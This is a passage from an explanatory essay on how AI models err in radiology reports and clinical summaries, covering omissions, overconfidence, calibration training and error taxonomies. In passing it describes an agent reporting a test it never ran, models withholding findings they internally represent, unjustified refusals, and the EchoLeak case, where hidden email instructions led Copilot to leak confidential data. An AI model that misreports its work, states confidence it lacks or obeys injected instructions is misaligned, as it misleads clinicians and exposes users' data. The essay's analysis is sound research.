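An omission from a radiology report can also mean different things. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit uncertainty, which radiologists convey with hedging phrases, from implicit uncertainty, which arises when they leave out part of their reasoning. If a report does not mention a nodule, the radiologist may have seen none, or may have seen something too minor or too doubtful to include.

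An omission becomes a false statement when the report adds "no lung nodule" or "no other abnormality". That statement is dishonest only if the model represented the nodule strongly enough. If a probe gives the nodule a probability of 30%, a model that writes "no lung nodule" may just have a high decision threshold. The evidence of dishonesty would be much stronger if the model answered "yes" when asked about the nodule and "no" after researchers erased it from the image, but still said there was no nodule in its report on the original image.

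Contradictions within a report seem to offer more direct evidence of dishonesty, though they may have other explanations. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, GPT-5 described signs of overinflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal. If it believed the description, it apparently did not believe the conclusion. But it may have had no settled belief about the lungs, and have based the description on the image and written "normal" because many reports end that way. Or it may have judged the overinflation too slight to matter.

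A system that was trying to mislead would be unlikely to contradict itself, because a reader can catch contradictions without looking at the image. A report that consistently denies a nodule the model has detected is more worrying.

### Descriptions of images the model never received

A radiologist who writes "unchanged since the previous X-ray" without opening that X-ray is being dishonest, because they know they have not looked. The same sentence is weaker evidence of dishonesty when it comes from a model like the one Banerjee and colleagues started with. That model had learned such phrases from radiologists' reports and may not represent whether it has an earlier scan.

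The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. He distinguished it from lying because a liar must have a view about what is true. If a model writes "unchanged" equally often with and without an earlier scan, Frankfurt's category fits better than any of Reason's categories. Researchers could test whether the model can detect that an earlier scan is missing by asking how many images it has received. If it reliably answers "one" and still describes a change since last year's scan, it is contradicting information that it can use.

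Some models seem to detect that an X-ray is missing. Three of the VLMs that Lotfinia and colleagues tested never reported a finding in noise or a photograph of a cat. But a model that reacts to an unusual image may still fail to detect when a real X-ray doesn't support its answer.

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, avoid this problem by using only real images. They keep a question the same, swap in an image with a different correct answer, and select the cases where the model goes from a right answer to a wrong one. They then measure the share of these cases in which the model is less confident with the new image, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means that confidence always falls. A score of 0.5 means that it falls as often as it rises, so the model is generally as confident in answers that the image contradicts as in those it supports. A stricter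 version includes only cases where the model gives the same answer to both images, so that a change in answer can't explain a change in confidence.

### Confident errors in RadLE 2.0

People readily call confident errors lies. Suvrankar Datta, who leads the RadLE research, told the physicians' podcast producer ReachMD that "these models very confidently lie to you". His laboratory released a second version of the RadLE test in July 2026, according to Ashoka University's page *Suvrankar Datta*. This version measures models' confidence and readiness to defer to a specialist as well as their accuracy.

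The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports how 16 models and a panel of radiologists scored on 200 cases. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". With high confidence, a right answer earned full points and a wrong answer lost the same number. "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

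On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists, whereas every model in the first RadLE scored far below them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognizing which cases to hand over to a radiologist. Many of the open-weight and specialized medical models answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

These results are good evidence of overconfidence, but they cannot show that a model lied, because the test records only what the model states. If a model internally represents pneumonia as almost certain and states the highest confidence, its report is honest even if the diagnosis is wrong. People also make honest errors with high confidence. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in which professionals diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-ray cases correctly while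 remaining very confident. Eyal Bercovich, a radiology researcher at the University of Haifa, attributes this to a limit of human decision-making, not a lack of professionalism.

Two systems can also get the same total score in very different ways. One model could score 760 by giving 138 right and 62 wrong answers, all with full confidence. Another could score 760 by giving 76 right answers with full confidence and answering "I don't know" 124 times. A radiologist would have much more reason to trust the second model's diagnoses.

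### When answering beats abstaining

Unlike the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize for encouraging guesses, RadLE 2.0 makes wrong answers costly. Datta told ReachMD that the score for each answer is the stated confidence multiplied by +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. If c is the confidence and p is the chance of being right, the expected score is

c × p − c × (1 − p) = c × (2p − 1).

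Answering with any confidence above zero therefore scores better than "I don't know" only when p is more than one half, which is also the break-even point under Kalai and colleagues' one-point penalty. This fits the research team's observation, reported by The Decoder, that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

The break-even point is one half only because the gain and the loss are equal. In the Spanish medical examination used in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), it is one quarter, because a wrong answer loses a third of the marks that a right one gains. The model's probabilities for the four options add up to one, so the largest is always at least one quarter, and a model that relied on them would never leave a question blank. The researchers instead estimated the probability that an answer was right from the model's record on its seven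 other examinations. They sorted those answers into ten equal groups by confidence and used the accuracy of the group that matched the new answer.

How often a model abstains is therefore a poor measure of honesty. A well-calibrated, honest model should answer every question on the Spanish examination but might decline many of the cases in RadLE 2.0. A model can also abstain too much. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) separately counts how many of 154 questions with no answer in the report a model answers anyway, and how many of 460 answerable questions it declines. A model that declined everything would make no errors on the unanswerable questions but would fail all the answerable ones.

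The formula also shows a weakness in the RadLE 2.0 rule, because an intermediate confidence level is never the best choice. If p is above one half, the expected score rises with c, so the highest confidence is best. If p is below one half, the best choice is "I don't know" or a confidence of zero.

A maximum of 2,000 points for 200 cases means 10 points per case, or 2.5 for each level of confidence if points are proportional to confidence. A reader who is right 60% of the time and honestly states a confidence of 2 would average 1 point per case. An equally accurate reader who always claimed 4 would average 2 points. The scoring may be more complicated, because Claude Fable 5's 758 points are not a multiple of 2.5, though partial credit or averaging over several runs could explain that. If the points are proportional, the rule penalizes confident errors but also rewards readers for exaggerating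 their confidence whenever they are more likely right than wrong. Training a model on this rule would teach it to use only the ends of the scale.

A scoring rule can reward intermediate confidence if the penalty for a wrong answer grows faster with stated confidence than the gain for a right one. The points in this table are invented to show how such a rule works.

| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
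|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | below 50% |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 50% to 62.5% |
| 2 | 7 | −9 | 62.5% to 78% |
| 3 | 9 | −16 | 78% to 90% |
| 4 | 10 | −25 | above 90% |

Under this rule, a reader who is right 60% of the time would, on average, gain 0.8 points by stating 1 and lose 4 by stating 4.

### Confidence that depends on the answer

A model's stated confidence is useful to a radiologist only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested this for eight open-weight VLMs, using 3,888 slices from brain MRI scans. Some slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and the rest from healthy volunteers. Each model classified every slice by whether it showed a tumor or gross abnormality and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.

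The researchers looked for a confidence threshold above which a hospital could accept a model's answers without review. On the patients' slices, no threshold brought the error rate of the accepted answers down to 5% for any model. If 10% errors were allowed, the hospital could accept Gemma-4-12B's answers on 24.4% of the slices and any other model's on at most 2.5%. MedGemma-4B's stated confidence averaged 95%, but it missed more than half of the lesions.

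Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended on which answer it gave. When it answered "yes", it averaged about 97%, whether it was right or wrong. When it answered "no", it averaged 90.5%, again whether it was right or wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate this habit from real knowledge of errors by splitting the covariance between confidence and correctness into two parts:

covariance = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + average covariance within each answer.

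Here q is the share of "yes" answers, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidence in "yes" and "no" answers. PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. The q(1 − q) term reflects only a tendency to state one answer more confidently than the other. The average within each answer shows whether the model is more confident when that answer is right than when it is wrong.

This explains why Gemma-4-12B's confidence correlated negatively with correctness among healthy volunteers (−0.82) but positively among patients. Every "yes" about a healthy volunteer is wrong, so the model was more confident in its errors than in its correct answers. Among patients, its "yes" answers were right more often than its "no" answers. The same habit therefore looks like severe overconfidence in the first group and some self-knowledge in the second.

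A model that attaches 97% to every "yes" is not necessarily dishonest, because its internal states may not represent any doubt. Xie and colleagues looked for such doubt in two small vision-language models by training classifiers on the models' internal states just before and just after an answer. They found that methods based on internal states separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence did. In their view, a stated "90% confident" is just more generated text, which depends on the prompt's wording, the output format and the training rewards.

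The models therefore encoded information about their reliability that they did not express. This resembles the mismatch that would show dishonesty, but it is not enough to establish it. The classifiers learned which internal patterns accompany errors by training on answers that researchers had marked right or wrong. The models themselves may not have learned to treat those patterns as signs of doubt, just as a person may blink more when mistaken without knowing it.

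### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model to express its uncertainty better. Their version of MedGemma writes the findings for a chest X-ray and then rates the report from 0 to 10, or rates each sentence separately. For whole reports, the reward is

λ × [s × log(p̂) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p̂)],

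where p̂ is the stated confidence converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The term s is an automatic score, also from 0 to 1, for how well the report agrees with a reference report, and λ is a scaling factor of 100. If s is 0.6, the reward is about −67 for stating 0.6 and −98 for stating 0.9, so honest intermediate confidence earns the most. The training adjusted only the part of the output that expresses confidence, and the quality of the reports hardly changed.

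The researchers measured calibration, which is how well the model's stated confidence matches its correctness. They grouped outputs with similar confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and correctness. The average gap fell from 0.642 to 0.106 for whole reports and from 0.438 to 0.239 for individual sentences. On a separate collection of X-rays that the model had not seen in training, it fell from 0.310 to 0.034. Agreement with clinicians improved less. When three raters assessed 50 reports, the correlation between their ratings and the model's confidence rose from 0.069 to 0.268.

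The table shows what happened when the researchers kept only the sentences above a given confidence.

| Sentences kept | Number | Supported by the reference report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42% |
| Confidence of 6 or more | 4,634 | 47% |
| Confidence of 8 or more | 2,106 | 56% |
| Confidence of 10 | 53 | 64% |

Sentences with higher confidence ratings were more often supported, but even among those rated 10 out of 10, only 64% were supported. Deleting every sentence rated below 10 also removed real findings, and the reports' overall quality score fell from 0.262 to 0.097. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore recommend that software flag doubtful sentences for a radiologist instead of deleting them.

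### Whether calibration counts as honesty

Bani-Harouni and colleagues say that their reward encourages "truthful self-assessment", and The Decoder describes RadLE 2.0 as rewarding honesty. There is good reason to treat calibration as part of honesty. "Ten out of ten" is a claim about how far a reader should trust the report, and if it is false, it misleads a radiologist who relies on it, whatever the model represented internally. Researchers can also measure calibration from outputs alone, whereas evidence about internal representations is hard to get.

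One objection to using calibration as a test of honesty is that calibration compares a statement with the facts, while honesty depends on what the speaker believes. The professionals who were right about 37% of difficult X-rays were badly calibrated, but they presumably believed what they said. A system can also be well calibrated even if its confidence ratings don't distinguish its more accurate reports from its less accurate ones. The reports in the MedGemma experiment had an average correctness of 0.252. A model that rated every report 3 out of 10 would have had a calibration error of about 0.05, half that of the trained model, but its ratings would not have helped a radiologist decide which reports to check.

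Hedging can be equally uninformative. A model that learns from radiologists' reports will write "possible pneumonia" where radiologists tend to write it. Bani-Harouni and colleagues point out that such phrases reproduce the radiologists' expressions of confidence and are not meant to express the model's own uncertainty.

The objection is right about the definition, so a low calibration error alone is weak evidence of honesty. It is more relevant to compare what a model states about its reliability with what it encodes internally. In the same experiment, the trained model's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.431 with the correctness of its reports, compared with 0.372 for a probe that predicted correctness from the model's internal states. After training, stated confidence was therefore at least as informative as the probe, which was not true of the models that Xie and colleagues tested.

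This still does not show that the model's stated confidence reflects its internal estimate. The probe and the stated confidence could be equally informative overall but disagree about individual reports, and the reports differed slightly in quality between the two conditions. A better test would compare both estimates for the same report, then change the internal estimate and see whether the stated confidence changed with it.

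## Does the classification work for tasks without medical images?

Language models also summarize patients' records, answer questions about documents, and act as software agents, which use tools such as web browsers and code editors largely on their own. The table gives an example of each kind of error in these tasks.

| Error | Summary of a patient's record | Answer drawn from a contract | Work of a software agent |
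|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | The summary gives an average temperature that nobody recorded | The answer mentions a late fee that is not in the contract | The agent deletes a file that had nothing to do with the task |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a penicillin allergy | The answer gives one of the two grounds for ending the contract | The agent adds a payment page but no code for failed payments |
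| Localization | The summary puts a blocked artery on the wrong side of the brain | The answer gives the customer's notice period as the supplier's | The agent makes the right change in the wrong file |

### Errors in text and in actions

The invented temperature is a real case from *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, which describes a system that drafts nurses' notes in several Taiwanese hospitals. In early tests, the system's language model sometimes produced an average temperature that was not in the record. The developers tightened the prompts and had nurses check every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. This remedy works only when the record already contains the exact information the reader needs. It would not work for describing the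 heart on an X-ray, because the image contains no sentence about the heart to copy.

Models also confuse left and right when they work only from text. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. Hallucination rates were 23% to 25%. About 45% of the hallucinations involved the wrong side, and another 31% were errors about which artery doctors had reopened. Mirrored images cannot explain these errors because the models received no images. The researchers suspect that models combine terms wrongly because the reports mention sides and arteries so often. Wrongly combined terms could therefore be enough to explain "right pleural effusion" as well.

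In most other texts, "place" has to mean whatever a fact belongs to, such as a person, a date or a clause in a contract. The category then covers almost any wrong detail. Some researchers use a broader category from the start. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) counts "inaccuracies" separately from hallucinations and omissions.

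Interpretive errors also have counterparts in text. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated 1,469 responses to clinicians' notes in African primary care and found hallucinations in 50 of them (3.4%). In one, the model interpreted "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", much as a radiologist might see a nodule but mistake it for a blood vessel.

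Agents are harder to fit into the three categories because they act as well as make statements. An agent that reports running a test it did not run makes an ordinary error of commission. But an action such as deleting a file is neither true nor false, so for actions "commission" has to mean doing something the task did not call for. When a report puts an effusion in the wrong place, that can count as one error or two. Editing the wrong file seems better counted as two, because one file still lacks the change and another now contains a change it should not have.

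Some agent failures do not fit the classification at all. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential data. The error would be that the attacker received the data, even if all of it was accurate, complete and supported by the user's files.

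### Hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied notes on mock primary care consultations, most of them written by a 2023 version of GPT-4. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes.

Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

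| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true of a single error, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so omissions were probably the greater danger overall. The consultations were not real, so both figures are based on reviewers' judgments of possible harm. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and they started from prompts used in its product.

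The rates of 1.47% and 3.45% are not directly comparable because the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second is a share of the sentences in the transcripts. Transcripts include greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note. If only a fifth of the transcript sentences were relevant, the notes would have left out about 17% of the relevant ones.

Differences in units also make it hard to compare studies. Kornblith's study of records from 100 real emergency visits found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. The 1.47% hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues found is a share of sentences, and their 191 hallucinations could have affected up to 42% of their 450 notes. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Implementation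 of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, which reused the method of Asgari and colleagues in Japan, warns against comparing its rates directly with theirs.

Kornblith's study also suggests where a physician should look for each kind of error. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. Most errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7.

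About 30% of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found were negations of clinically relevant facts. If a patient mentions a fever and the note reads "no fever", the error is both a commission and an omission, like a false "no lung nodule" in a radiology report.

### Who decides what was relevant?

Radiologists share conventions about what a report must contain. They may disagree about minor findings, but few would say that a report on a chest X-ray can leave out a suspicious nodule. No comparable rule determines which of a patient's remarks on sleep, work and a sore knee belong in a summary, so someone has to decide what was relevant before researchers can count omissions.

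Asgari and colleagues left this decision to their reviewers. Settling the reviewers' disagreements produces a single answer for each sentence, but it does not measure how often two doctors would independently consider the same remark relevant. Distinguishing major from minor errors helps, because doctors may agree more readily that a summary needs a fact if it could change the treatment.

Another approach is to let the user decide what is relevant. According to epocrates, physicians in a 10-week pilot at Stanford Health Care received AI drafts of hospital summaries overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. Stanford University (2026) describes the summaries as safe and says that physicians who used the tool had lower burnout scores. A physician who knows the patient is in a good position to judge relevance. But automation bias could lead a busy physician to accept a draft without noticing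 what is missing, so edits may reveal only some omissions.

Developers can also specify in advance what a note must contain. In one prompt, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to include all important negative findings and always to state whether the patient had drug allergies. Across 25 notes, this prompt led to 10 major omissions and one major hallucination, compared with 24 and four for an earlier prompt. In another series of prompts, major omissions fell from 61 to zero. These results may be too favorable, because the team refined and tested its prompts on the same transcripts. Specifying the contents also makes omissions easier to count, since anyone can check whether a note mentions allergies, but it does not help with relevant facts that the developers did not anticipate.

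An evaluation of a hospital record assistant shows how much easier it is to count commissions. Bodanki and colleagues studied Epic IP Insights, which summarizes patients' records, in a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they had an automated checker examine 40,452 claims in 671 summaries, and it flagged 11.79% as hallucinations. In a test on five other summaries, the checker agreed with physicians on 96.95% of claims. Disagreement on 3% of claims is not trivial when the checker flags only about 12%, but the method at least has a clear standard, which is whether the record supports the claim.

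The assistant used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, which Yesil Science describes as ignoring more than 94% of the record. This may correspond to a radiologist's search error. But notes in a hospital record often repeat one another, and many are irrelevant to the patient's current problem, so the 94% figure is not an omission rate. To find that rate, someone would have to read the unused notes and decide which facts the summary needed.

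Evaluations of general-purpose models usually use a reference answer as the standard. When asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o named the active ingredient of this Parkinson's drug and described its use and risks. The reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc and titanium dioxide, so an automated analysis counted their absence as an omission. A patient with an allergy might need that list, but many people who ask the question would not.

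Some tasks have a clear standard. Another question asked for all positive whole numbers that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all three ordered solutions in its working but gave only one in its final answer. A reader can see that two are missing without judging relevance. For software agents, tests can make part of the standard explicit, but they cover only the requirements that someone thought to test. A user who asks for a payment page may not mention failed payments, although an experienced programmer would know to handle them.

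Even a clear request may be a poor standard for judging an answer. When Shin asked models to report only on a lung nodule, an answer that left out a collapsed lung followed the request but still endangered the patient.

### A classification based on human cognition

Ezell and colleagues propose a way to investigate harmful incidents involving AI agents, drawing on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They distinguish three kinds of cause. System factors include training and design, and contextual factors include the user's instructions, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action.

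They illustrate cognitive errors with an agent that adds payments to a website through the company Stripe. The last column of the table adds the closest category of radiologists' errors.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent overlooks an existing connection point in the code and plans a duplicate | Commission |
| Understanding | The agent does not grasp what a subscription involves, so it writes no code for recurring bills | Omission |
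| Decision-making | The agent builds its own form for card details instead of using Stripe's safer one | None |
| Action | The agent does not add proper error handling | Omission |

This scheme separates failures that look alike but need different remedies. Explaining subscriptions to the agent might prevent the first omission but not the second. Investigators can also use the scheme to decide what evidence to collect, such as the agent's activity logs, its reasoning traces and details of its tools.

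Agents' logs are sometimes better evidence than eye tracking. A radiologist can detect some nodules without looking directly at them, but an agent cannot have read the code in a file if its logs show that it never opened the file or received the contents some other way. If the agent did open the file, the logs may not show whether it misunderstood the code or made a bad decision. Reasoning traces can help, although Ezell and colleagues warn that the traces do not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

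With EchoLeak, for example, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognize the hidden instructions as malicious or had recognized them and complied anyway. Training it to recognize such instructions would help only in the first case. Ezell and colleagues stress that their categories describe observable behavior and do not imply that agents think as people do. They do not test whether investigators would choose the same categories or whether those categories lead to better remedies.

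Zhao and Liu (2025), in *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research*, did test remedies based on a different scheme, which draws partly on Reason's account of human error. They divided language models' text-classification mistakes into gaps in knowledge, faults in reasoning and difficulties with complex input, then designed remedies for the most common kinds. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.2 percentage points across five models, but by less on tasks where it already exceeded 85%.

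This result is encouraging, but improving on the original model does not show that the diagnosis mattered. A stronger test would also give models remedies meant for a different kind of error and check whether those remedies helped less. The theory also fits the data imperfectly. Zhao and Liu describe knowledge errors as dominant, yet report that reasoning errors were slightly more common on average (50.5% compared with 44.4%). The mix varied by task. Knowledge errors made up 58.4% of errors in medical transcripts, while reasoning errors made up 75.3% of those in legal reasoning.

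### A classification built from models' errors

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) derives its categories from models' mistakes instead of a theory of human error. Its method, ErrorMap, gives a language model a wrong answer and, when available, a reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. The language model lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement and writes a short label for the first major error. It then groups the labels into categories, revises the categories as it receives more labels, and assigns each error to one of them.

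Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this method to about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 sets of tasks, including medical questions, mathematics, programming and tool use. The resulting taxonomy, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. The largest is "missing required element", with 15.6% of errors, followed by misinterpretation of the task (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%). Omission therefore emerged as a major category even though nobody had specified it in advance.

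Commissions are spread over several categories, including irrelevant content (7.1%), factual errors (5.7%) and reports of problems that do not exist (1.0%). Localization has no category of its own. The category for tool-use errors covers "missing, wrong, or extraneous" calls, so it mixes omissions with commissions. Many of the other errors concern calculation, counting or formatting. A wrong sum could count as a commission, because the input does not support it, but a developer could not tell from that label that the model needs a calculator.

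The best argument for this approach is that it can reveal errors that a theory of human perception would not predict, such as unjustified refusals. It can also correct assumptions about what a benchmark measures. On three difficult benchmarks that require reasoning, about 44% of errors had little to do with reasoning and were often mistakes in calculation, counting or completeness. On one of these benchmarks, ErrorMap's results for GPT-4o resembled those of an earlier manual analysis.

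The evidence that the labels are reliable is weaker. A second language model chose the assigned category over a random alternative 92% of the time, but rejecting a random category is often easy. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, the two labels described different errors in 25% of the pairs. The overall categories were more stable. A new run with different wording and a larger sample reproduced most of them, with 88% precision and recall.

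The method is also limited because it records only the first major error. It would give the X-ray draft in the running example one label for its three errors. This avoids double counting, but a physician needs to know about all three.

### Do the categories predict remedies?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the categories to choose improvements, but do not test any remedies. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) review about 60 published results and argue that remedies usually work on particular groups of errors. For example, running calculations in Python reduces errors in arithmetic, counting and unit conversion, and software that restricts the form of the output reduces formatting errors.

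One remedy can therefore cover several ErrorAtlas categories. Arbuzov and colleagues express the total benefit of a set of remedies as

share of errors removed = Σ pᵢ × max rᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ is the share of errors in category i and rᵢⱼ is the fraction of them that remedy j removes. The maximum means that only the best remedy for each category counts. In ErrorAtlas, computation, counting and unit conversion make up 14.9% of errors. If Python removed 80% of these, it would remove about 12% of all errors.

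The formula is useful only if the shares stay fairly stable. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that this is plausible within a fixed setting, such as reviewing one kind of contract with the same tools and standards, but that new kinds of error can keep appearing across all possible tasks. Their evidence comes from research with different models and tests, and they acknowledge that combining remedies does not always give the sum of their separate benefits.

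An error's category is least useful for choosing a remedy when the error is an omission. ErrorAtlas gives both the missing ingredients of Tasmar and the missing solutions to the equation as examples of incomplete answers. A clearer question might have produced the ingredients. Gemini had already found the missing solutions, so its final answer needed to be checked against its working. The first error resembles an omission in a radiology draft caused by a narrow request, and the second resembles a finding that the model detected but did not report.

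Experiments with clinical text also show that a remedy for omissions need not increase commissions. Changing a decision threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error, but in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a paper on strokes, dividing the work among several agents reduced hallucinations from 33.6% to 20.6% and omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%.

But a remedy that seems to suit an error can make it worse. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from each transcript before it wrote the note, much as CLarGen lists abnormalities before it writes a CT report. GPT-4 made 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations this way, compared with 24 and four when it wrote the note without this step. The comparison used only 25 transcripts and one way of extracting facts, so it does not rule out the approach. The errors may have increased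 because the extraction step lost or distorted facts that GPT-4 would otherwise have read in the transcript.
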